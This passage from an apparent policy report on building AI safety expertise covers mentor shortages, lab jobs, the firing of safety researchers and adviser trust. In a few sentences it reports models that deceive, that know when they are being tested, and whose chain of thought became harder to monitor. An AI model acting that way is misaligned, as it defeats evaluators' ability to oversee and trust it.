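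Zurek reports that research managers are also particularly hard to find, although a good one need not be an outstanding researcher. Heads of operations are scarce too, and an organisation without one may be unable to take on several researchers it could otherwise employ. Zurek had been in the field for only four months when writing this. The claim about mentors relied heavily on MATS, so the two studies are not really independent, but Zurek says that research by BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, reached similar conclusions.

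METR is well funded but could not find enough people to hire in the summer of 2026, when it had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) relayed these details from Business Insider's visit to METR's Berkeley office. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money, so the supply of talent limited its growth. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited which questions the team could study, especially about how AI systems reason internally.

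Demand has grown since. In its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* (2026), METR says it wants to run more evaluations, and run them faster, while replacing its best-known test, which is nearly too easy for the strongest models. By early September it was offering $402,048 to $578,583 for a cyberforensics specialist, as Ottenheimer noted with some scorn in *METR DFIR Role* (2026).

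An employer that reports a staff shortage may just be paying too little, and METR does pay less than AI companies in one respect. Its president, Chris Painter, says its salaries are close to theirs but come without shares, which can be worth a great deal at a frontier lab. To protect its independence, METR also refuses money from the labs and their employees. Painter thinks clear rules or industry norms might persuade more lab staff to join, and that the field could then expand very quickly. If so, some of the missing expertise already exists inside the labs. Hiring those people would help METR immediately, but the labs would lose them, so the total amount of expertise would stay the same.

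### How fast the number of mentors can grow

A simple model shows how slowly supervision grows when it depends on earlier supervision. Suppose the field has 100 mentors, each mentor trains three people a year, and a tenth of those trained become mentors three years later. Three a year is a realistic load, since MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and a mentor might take part in two or three cohorts a year. The tenth and the three years are guesses. If M(t) is the number of mentors in year t, then

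M(t) = M(t−1) + 0.3 × M(t−3)

because each mentor in year t−3 produces 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 new mentors in year t. There are still 100 mentors in year 2, since nobody trained under the model is ready. The number reaches 130 in year 3, 190 in year 5 and 229 in year 6. In the long run it grows by about 21% a year, which means doubling every 3.7 years. If the whole field meanwhile kept up its growth of 40% a year, each mentor would have about 16% more people to look after every year.

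Changing one assumption at a time shows what would help:

| Change to the model | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 130 | 229 |
| Each mentor trains 10% more people | 100 | 133 | 243 |
| Trainees become mentors after two years | 130 | 160 | 307 |
| 50 experienced mentors join from outside in year 0 | 150 | 195 | 344 |
| A fifth of trainees become mentors | 100 | 160 | 376 |
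| A tenth of mentors leave every year | 81 | 103 | 150 |

Giving mentors help is the easiest of these changes but has a small effect. MATS assigns research managers to support its fellows and their mentors, and in winter 2023–24 the median mentor reported getting 10% more done as a result. If all of that gain went into training, there would be 14 extra mentors by year 6. MATS also reported that mentors' mentoring ability improved by 18% on average, which might matter more if better teaching produces more future mentors.

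The largest gain by year 6 comes from raising the share of trainees who go on to supervise. MATS's interviewees thought field-builders might do more good by training people to set research agendas than by adding more people to work on existing ones. They suggested teaching a wider view of the field, including forecasting and the economics of computing, and using standard written assessments of each fellow's judgement and independence. They also wanted governance trainees to work inside congressional offices and agencies. It is unknown whether any of this would double the share.

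In the first two years, recruiting experienced people from outside the field helps most. Several organisations advise senior professionals on moving into AI safety, but Zurek thinks that none yet works at scale, and that employers mostly have to choose between juniors who share their aims and seniors who don't. Retention also matters, because losing one mentor in ten each year removes most of the growth, as the last row of the table shows. Mentors who stay in the field but move to jobs with no time for teaching reduce growth just as much as those who leave.

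Real programmes do not have to wait for their own graduates to become mentors. In winter 2024–25, MATS brought in fewer mentors than it had hoped and accepted only 77 fellows. Eighteen months later it was making about 120 offers. It could grow faster than the model would allow because it can recruit mentors from the labs and institutes that trained them. The field as a whole has fewer such places to recruit from.

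### Applicants whom programmes reject or misdirect

Programmes that reject nearly everyone may be turning away many people who would have done well. Reviewers in the largest programmes have thousands of applications and little time for each. When MATS analysed its own selection, it found that all the information in an application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows, depending on the cohort. In three cohorts, a standard coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to how well fellows then did. A test like this looks less predictive than it is when only those who passed are rated, because they differ less from one another than applicants as a whole do. The analysis still recommended that MATS stop relying on the test.

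Some applicants are also more likely to be rejected than others. Fellowships select mainly for research ability, so people who are good at running things struggle to get the experience employers ask for. One reader of Zurek's essay complained that most places are in the United States and Britain, and that the few open to the rest of the world are for technical people. Zurek told another reader that experienced fieldbuilders exist outside AI safety but have no common meeting place where employers could find them. A third reader disagreed, pointing out that environmental and labour movements have employed such people for decades and suggesting that the field may be looking in the wrong places.

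Critics also worry that the field attracts some people who may do more good elsewhere. A commenter on Bergal's essay had met dozens of people with experience in areas such as public health who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills or interests. Someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless may well do more good by continuing. Another commenter replied that AI safety needs managers, recruiters and policy staff as well as researchers, and mentioned knowing two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work in the field. The second commenter agreed that some people should not switch, and said that Kairos, which runs SPAR, had tried wording its decision emails so that applicants better suited to other work would consider it.

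In the programmes' defence, MATS says it deliberately looks for people whom the usual routes overlook. Rejected applicants can also reapply, and MATS found that returning applicants do better than first-timers, mainly because more of them get through the early stages. And if a lack of supervision limits the field, admitting more beginners would just leave more people waiting for jobs instead of fellowships. But this is only a partial defence, because Zurek found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Zurek's remedies include some very inexpensive ones, such as telling applicants when they narrowly missed a place and sending them straight to the interview stage of a similar programme.

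## What does working inside a frontier AI lab add, and what does it cost?

Frontier labs are an obvious place to train people for the critical period because they employ many of the senior researchers whom newcomers need as supervisors, and they have models and computing power that no fellowship can offer. But jobs at these labs may also bring that period closer. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) draws on three surveys of people the organisation considers experts, and its recommendation is "it's complicated". When the organisation updated the article in August 2024, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explained that the events of the intervening year had made them more worried about lab jobs.

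### What people learn inside

Lab staff learn much of what they know by doing the work, and would struggle to write it down. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Chips fail, the model's errors sometimes jump for no obvious reason, and staff have to decide whether to carry on, return to a saved copy or start again. Published papers usually describe the method that worked and leave out most of these decisions. An inspector who had made a few of these decisions would find it easier to judge whether a company could have stopped a run sooner.

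Lab staff also work with the newest models before anyone outside sees them, and models' behaviour can change sharply between generations. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, host Nathan Labenz gave the example of deception, which seemed to appear quite suddenly at a certain scale of training. Labenz therefore thought that aligning the best freely available model was quite different work from aligning a lab's latest one. This matters less for interpretability, because researchers understand so little about existing models that outsiders still have plenty to discover. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, said in a *Scoop* interview (Mills, 2026) that models now know when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

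Researchers need more than access to the model to answer some questions. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and monitoring systems search it for signs of trouble. When the chain of thought in OpenAI's Astra models became harder to monitor, Tomek Korbak, then a researcher there, helped look for the root cause, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's October 2026 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. An outsider with access to the models might have measured the change, but tracing its cause probably also required records of how the company had trained them.

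Employees also learn how a company decides to release something. OpenAI's published framework sets out the formal steps, but only staff find out which objections delay a launch, how late somebody can still raise one, and whose support is decisive. The people with formal authority don't always have the final say. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. Altman regained control after employees threatened to leave, and then replaced the board. After that, anyone who hoped to change the company's course had to persuade its staff as well as its directors.

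Outsiders can still do a good deal. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and Labenz's guest, pointed out that Redwood Research helped pioneer AI control from outside the labs. AI control is the study of how to use models safely even if they are untrustworthy.

### Skills, influence and credibility

The benefits of working at a lab arrive at different times, though advocates of lab jobs often treat them as one. People build skills during the job and keep them when they leave. They have influence over the company only while they work there. Their credibility with politicians and the public is most useful when they leave or afterwards. A job can provide some of these benefits without the others. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. This gave him technical skill and later a large audience, but probably little say over safety.

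80,000 Hours considers the labs among the best places to gain experience for a career in AI safety. It suggests that people who want direct influence take jobs focused on catastrophic risk, such as alignment research, information security, some governance research and writing the rules for releasing models. It thinks people in those jobs can reduce risk even if their employer is making things worse overall. They can also work through all the details of putting an idea into a product, which Todd regards as a big part of the value. 80,000 Hours is less hopeful about changing a company's culture and advises against making that a main reason to join.

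People who expect a lab to behave recklessly sometimes still defend joining it, using an argument known as "ten people on the inside", which Labenz thought came from Redwood Research. A handful of worried employees might get a careless company to take the easiest precautions, and the first few precautions may bring a large share of the possible gain in safety. Todd agreed and added that such employees could raise the alarm if things got out of hand, but he doubted that many people could tolerate the job. He said that people who disagree with a company's mission tend to last only a couple of years, and that nearly everyone at OpenAI who was especially worried about safety had left. The argument depends on these employees being there at the decisive moment, so anyone who lasts two years would have to time their arrival well.

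A lab career may impress legislators, but it can also damage credibility. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of former lab staff, especially those who still own shares. METR takes this concern seriously enough to refuse money from lab employees.

### Does the work speed up AI?

The main objection to taking a lab job as preparation is that the work speeds up AI development, which leaves everyone else less time to prepare. The leading labs are competing to build very powerful, general AI quickly, and 80,000 Hours thinks that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these labs help them do so, including jobs in sales, marketing and fundraising.

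Safety research can have the same effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is widely considered an alignment technique. It also made models much more useful, which brought money into the field and arguably sped it up. 80,000 Hours still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance. In 2024, it judged that building larger models speeds progress most and that work done after pretraining speeds it less. OpenAI's plans in 2026 for its largest run of reinforcement learning suggest that these later stages now contribute more than they did.

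Some people reply that one more employee makes almost no difference, but one adviser's estimate of that difference is a poor guide to jobs at a frontier lab. The adviser, whom 80,000 Hours quotes anonymously, reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one extra researcher would add about 1/6,000 to the work of advancing AI. The adviser thought that a safety-minded person who learned from that work, and was better placed closer to the critical period, would bring a much larger benefit. However, the team that pretrains a leading model is far smaller than a conference, and each member does more to advance the most capable systems than the average NeurIPS author does.

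80,000 Hours is wary of the adviser's argument because people can use it to excuse unethical actions. It also rejects the related claim that somebody else would do the job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, the chosen candidate will probably do more harm than the runner-up.

A bolder reply is that faster progress now could be safer. If labs hold back while the world's supply of chips keeps growing, a later advance could use all those chips at once, and AI would improve too abruptly for anyone to adapt. An unusually responsible company might also keep less careful ones from taking the lead. 80,000 Hours takes both arguments seriously, but it notes that the second requires such a company to exist. It also thinks Sam Altman weakened the first, which OpenAI itself had made, by pursuing large ventures to produce more computing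 power.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects lab work altogether. It argues that no lab has outlined a workable way to align AI smarter than people, that labs spend most of their resources on making such AI work at all, and that one more safety researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees with part of this. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He nevertheless stayed at the company, which he believed was trying its best.

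Todd thinks much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger. Someone who considers catastrophe very likely and alignment research hopeless will want an indefinite pause, and will see lab work as useless or harmful. Someone who thinks AI is coming anyway and humanity will probably get through has more reason to want careful people inside the labs.

### Pay, shares and colleagues

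Lab jobs may also change what people believe. Salaries are high, and shares usually reward employees for staying, at least for the first few years. Some people stay longer than they think they should. Colleagues also influence beliefs, since labs tend to attract and keep people who believe in the company's decisions. Todd thinks the bias can start before people apply, because it is convenient to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays well.

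Advisers can also have conflicts of interest. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that she owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a reason to read other views, although it doesn't make 80,000 Hours' advice wrong, and that advice is fairly critical of the labs.

80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends and savings outside the company and being ready to quit. Todd suggests telling a few blunt friends beforehand, perhaps in writing, what the company would have to do to make you leave or reconsider. Standards often slip gradually, and a written promise makes that easier to notice. These precautions are sensible, but neither source offers evidence of how well they work.

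Money does not keep everyone at a lab. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares in the company would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain from raising its value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Hubinger has criticised the situation frankly from inside. But both men noticed that they disagreed with where things were going. The critics worry more about people who gradually stop noticing, and a few outspoken examples can't show how common that is.

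### Knowledge that cannot leave the building

Confidentiality can prevent employees from sharing what they have learned with the people who need it. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to make departing employees sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or admitting that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies, as the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).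 It also pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff.

Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, later said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns that agreements researchers sign with a lab may also prevent them from taking its important alignment discoveries elsewhere.

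This objection applies less to skills. An agreement can cover a result or the details of a model, but a former employee still knows how to run an experiment and what usually goes wrong in training. Labs also publish much of what they learn. The details that remain secret, such as an unreleased model's recent behavior, are often the ones officials would need in an emergency. A lab can share those safely if it gives somebody the job of talking to outsiders. OpenAI did this when it made Korbak the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and it dismissed him a few weeks after METR published its report.

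### Dissolved teams and dismissed researchers

OpenAI had already lost one well-known group of safety researchers. In 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to work out how to align AI much more capable than people, and publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power. In spring 2024 several senior members left, citing a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the computing power. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* named the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, among the departures. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Within weeks, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman would lead a new Safety and Security Committee.

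Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described this as part of a pattern that Platformer had also seen in some form at Meta and Google. Executives support a safety team for a while, lose interest and gradually cut its funding. Some employees speak out, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The OpenAI team's influence depended on a promise it could not enforce. Its members' skills lasted longer than that influence, and by July 2026 Leike was working at Anthropic.

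The people OpenAI dismissed in 2026 held unusually useful positions. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Besides Korbak, OpenAI had fired Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a leader of its safety case programme. Balesni was trying to arrange commitments between companies to keep their models monitorable. This required the trust of OpenAI's board members and executives, as well as contacts elsewhere, so it would have been very hard for an outside researcher.

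OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not describe them. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, it also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers gave more detail:

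- Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job.
- Wang said the reason she received was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, she had access to the inbox for recruiting, had already asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.
- Balesni said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

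They also denied leaking a story about Astra to the news site The Information. Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish and the three have their reputations to protect. Their letter acknowledges that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way, so people acting in good faith could have disagreed about where the limits were. In 2024 OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had written a critical memo. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* cautioned that the public had heard only Aschenbrenner's side.

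Korbak and others wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to set clear rules on working with outside safety organisations and to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They also worried that the company might use their dismissal as a reason to restrict METR.

In defense of lab jobs, much of the three researchers' work survives. METR's report on the breach is public, and another employer can hire all three. But OpenAI chose who could speak to METR and could withdraw that permission immediately. A replacement can take over Korbak's contacts quickly, but will need time to earn the same trust, and may be more guarded after seeing what happened to him.

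### Speaking in public

Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in search of a more cautious company, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry because neither company was acting responsibly. He thought their safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful systems. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

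Politicians responded within days. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members of Congress who called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu was promoting a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee. But Republican leaders showed no sign of hurrying, and the House had only four more working days before the November elections. New York's city council moved faster. It was considering several AI bills and called Coxon to a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

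Inside experience got Coxon a hearing but did not persuade everyone. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee because it would spare their own staff from learning a great deal about AI. This suggests Congress had too few people ready to assess a warning.

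Coxon's evidence was also stronger on some points than on others. He knew how recent models behaved and what his colleagues believed. But he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, and that he worried about what competition would make it do later. Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict, and Coxon's four months there gave him little time to judge whether it would keep that promise.

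Two months earlier, a much larger group had spoken up without resigning. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. The employees said that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to coordinate a slowdown across the frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Their jobs made the claim about automation more credible, since few outsiders could see how close the companies were.

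Company leaders signed the statement too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. About a third of the signatories, 394, worked at OpenAI. Wang had coined the term "pacing". The leaders' support made the statement harder to dismiss, but it also reflected how little the statement required of their companies. It called for government action and committed no signatory to slowing down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. In September, President Trump ruled out a national slowdown, although some labs did slow parts of their work that autumn.

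### Where lab staff go next

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of where safety staff go after leaving a lab. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells current lab employees that they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon", and offers a few former OpenAI employees as examples. These and the other cases above give a rough picture:

| Person | Work at a lab | Next step |
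|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Led governance work at OpenAI | Chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Policy researcher at OpenAI | Founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress |
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment at OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Jasmine Wang | Policy research intern at OpenAI | Led a team at the UK institute, then returned to OpenAI |
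| Tomek Korbak | Alignment work at Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Left the industry |

The list overrepresents people who did something newsworthy, since someone who left a safety team for an ordinary software job would not appear on it. But it includes two people who took what they had learned to a public body, which is the outcome that the case for lab jobs as training most depends on. Others have used their credibility without joining a public body. A group of former OpenAI employees and independent experts urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's conversion to a for-profit structure, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

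People who leave a lab sometimes start a competing one. Seven people left OpenAI in 2021, partly over differences about safety, and founded Anthropic. Anthropic has since given safety researchers another place to work, and 80,000 Hours thinks its 2023 policy on scaling up models responsibly influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is also one of the competitors that Coxon accused of racing towards superintelligence.

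## How is trust with policymakers built and lost?

Jacob Coxon's resignation got the attention of dozens of members of Congress within days. But an official who needs advice for an urgent decision will usually call someone they already know. Few officials can check a technical claim about AI, so they judge the person who makes it. Judging a stranger means reading their past work, asking colleagues about them and finding out who pays them, which takes too long in an emergency.

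In quieter times, officials can learn whether an adviser is discreet and whether their earlier advice was accurate, including when they called a problem minor or admitted not knowing. Discretion matters because a minister who asks a basic question doesn't want to read about it in a newspaper. Officials can test an adviser through small favours, such as explaining a term before a hearing or correcting a draft overnight, when little depends on the answer. They also want to know what the adviser stands to gain. This often counts against AI experts, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the labs or own shares in them.

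Research on officials mostly supports the importance of personal contact. In 2002 Simon Innvær and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of health policymakers, covering about 2,000 interviews. Thirteen of the studies reported that personal contact with researchers helped officials use evidence, and thirteen reported that timely, relevant findings did. Eight reported mutual mistrust as an obstacle. Kathryn Oliver and colleagues examined 145 newer studies in 2014 and again found relationships with researchers among the most frequently mentioned factors. These studies record what people say about their habits, which may differ from what they do.

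*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, used lobbying records and found that when a member of Congress moved to a committee on a different subject, lobbyists connected to that member tended to take up the new subject too. Lobbyists with specialist knowledge earned a premium, but those with many connections earned a larger one. Because lobbyists sell access, their pay may exaggerate how much personal connections matter to an official looking for honest advice. An adviser whom officials know may also fail to change their minds. Carol Weiss, who studied congressional committees in the 1980s, found that staff often used analysis to support positions they already held.

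### Haas's theory of epistemic communities

The best-known theory of how experts gain influence over governments comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in an area and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share:

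1. values that give them a reason to act
2. beliefs about what causes the problems in their area, and therefore about what each policy would do
3. standards for judging whether a claim is sound
4. a common policy project, which they presumably pursue because they think it will improve human welfare

A pressure group can manage without the second and third, since its members may want the same law for unrelated reasons.

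Uncertainty creates the demand for such experts. Haas had in mind problems where a country's success depends on what other countries choose, or where people can only partly estimate the consequences of acting. His examples included avoiding nuclear war and responding to a suspected threat to the ozone layer. Officials then need to know how a process works and what would probably follow from each option. Raw data isn't enough for this, so they depend on the experts' interpretation. They may accept the experts' view of their country's interests, or work out those interests themselves from what the experts have told them is important. If experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence becomes part of the institution and can outlast the political conditions that first allowed it.

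AI policy involves both kinds of uncertainty, but the people who work on AI safety fit the definition only loosely. They broadly share a wish to prevent catastrophe, but they disagree about whether the main danger is misuse or models with aims of their own. Some rely on theoretical arguments that others won't accept without an experiment. Their approaches range from joining the labs to banning superintelligence. However, a group may not need to fully meet Haas's definition to have influence. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes the American experts on nuclear arms control as several factions that shared common ground against various rivals.

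Haas also accepted that power and domestic politics limit what experts can do. He cited John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in which experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. AI policy was probably removed from political conflict in 2019, but it no longer was by the autumn of 2026. The evidence for the theory also has a weakness. Haas's contributors tried to compare countries with and without active expert groups, but according to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013), most research has concentrated on groups of scientists and on single cases. A researcher who studies one case has good reason to pick a group that achieved something, so this literature doesn't show how often well-organised experts fail.

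### Fellowships, institutes and secondments

Several organisations have tried to get people who understand AI into official posts, the step that Haas thought made influence lasting. Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* gives a reason to start early. Leicht expects the most important decisions to come between the arrival of human-level AI and superintelligence, and thinks most detailed proposals for superintelligence written before then will miss the point. Officials who understand AI would be useful whichever proposals turn out to be right, so Leicht wants well-informed people to seek government jobs. California revived parts of a vetoed bill, which suggests that Leicht is too pessimistic about early proposals, at least for nearer problems.

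A government fellowship pays a specialist to work in a congressional office or federal agency, usually for about a year. The office gets an extra staff member at little or no cost, and the fellow meets people who may later ask them for advice. TechCongress sends technologists of all kinds to Congress, while the Horizon Institute for Public Service concentrates on AI and other emerging technologies. In a secondment, an organisation lends an employee to the government, as when GovAI lent Markus Anderljung to the British Cabinet Office. Policy institutes such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, publish research and employ people who move in and out of government.

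| Organisation | Start | Early funding | An early visible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | 2015 | Philanthropic | First two fellows in Congress, 2016 |
| GovAI | 2018, at Oxford | Philanthropic | Jade Leung, who helped found it, joins the British government's AI safety team, 2023 |
| CSET | Early 2019 | $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy | Founding director joins the White House, 2021 |
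| Horizon | 2022 | Nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy | Fellows in several federal departments and congressional committees, 2023 |

TechCongress and Horizon could place people within about a year because a placement needs only a willing office and someone to pay the salary. Influencing a major policy took longer, and the clearest example is probably CSET's work on computer chips. In October 2022, almost four years after CSET opened, the US government restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. CSET researchers had published detailed studies of the supply chain, and one of them, Saif Khan, had joined the White House staff. The government had its own reasons for the controls, so it is hard to know how much CSET changed them.

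CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, moved to the White House two years after the center opened, but most of the preparation had been done earlier. He had already run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, so Open Philanthropy's $55 million funded an institute led by someone officials already trusted. A new institute with the same budget but an unknown director could have taken much longer to reach the White House.

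### The press criticism of 2023

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for Horizon fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on congressional committees that deal with AI. Critics objected to a billionaire's foundation paying people who might help write the rules. They said the network drew attention from present harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, to speculative catastrophes. They also feared that licences for advanced AI, which some people in the network supported, would protect the leading labs from smaller competitors. Open Philanthropy's ties to those labs, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, made this last worry more serious.

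Horizon replied that it does not tell fellows what to advocate and that host offices choose whom to take. Its defenders can add that Congress has few technical staff of its own, and that scientific societies have paid for fellows there since the 1970s. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. If Horizon had withdrawn its fellows, the companies' share of the outside advice would have grown.

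The reply answers the charge that donors give fellows instructions, but it doesn't address selection. A programme that recruits mainly from people worried about catastrophe doesn't need to tell them what to say. Haas's theory partly supports the critics. He expected a community with enough power inside the bureaucracy to "insinuate its views" into wider politics, and he treated this as a normal way for experts to gain lasting influence. Whether such influence is undue depends largely on whether officials know who is paying and also hear from experts who disagree. Disclosure helps with the first, but the second requires funders with other views to pay for fellows too.

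Critical press coverage also makes the relationship less useful, even when it is unfair. A senator gains little from a free expert who attracts news stories about billionaires, and fellows under suspicion may have to avoid the subjects they know best.

### Elections, turnover and new names

Relationships with officials lose much of their value when the officials leave. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when the senator left office. The loss was immediate and lasting. They kept about three quarters of their revenue, which suggests that clients were also paying for their other contacts and their knowledge of how Congress works. An adviser who knows only one senator would presumably lose more.

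A new president can undo the policies that advisers helped to shape and replace the officials who listened to them. By 2023 Matheny was running the RAND Corporation, a large research institute that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In October David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. Because AI safety groups had worked closely with the Biden administration, they now had to overcome a reputation for being partisan.

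The Biden administration had also created the US AI Safety Institute, in late 2023. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the name. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That name fits an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 directing agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

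The American institute's work continued after its name changed. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, manages voluntary reviews of new models, which have covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Technical skill has therefore kept some of its value under an administration hostile to many of the people who built the institute. Britain's institute had an easier time. It remained the government's main tester of advanced AI through a change of government in 2024 and a change in its name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025.

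### Who was consulted about the Super Intelligence Force?

In late September 2026 it was still unclear whether the White House wanted an AI task force. *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (Gold, 2026) reported on the 29th that it did not seem to be a priority. Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. That can't have left much time for broad consultation, and the outsiders known to have visited the White House that week were company executives. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord with no penalties or timetable. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign.

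The Force's leaders are all serving officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. None of them made a career in AI safety. Kupor spent years at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has helped fund a campaign against AI regulation.

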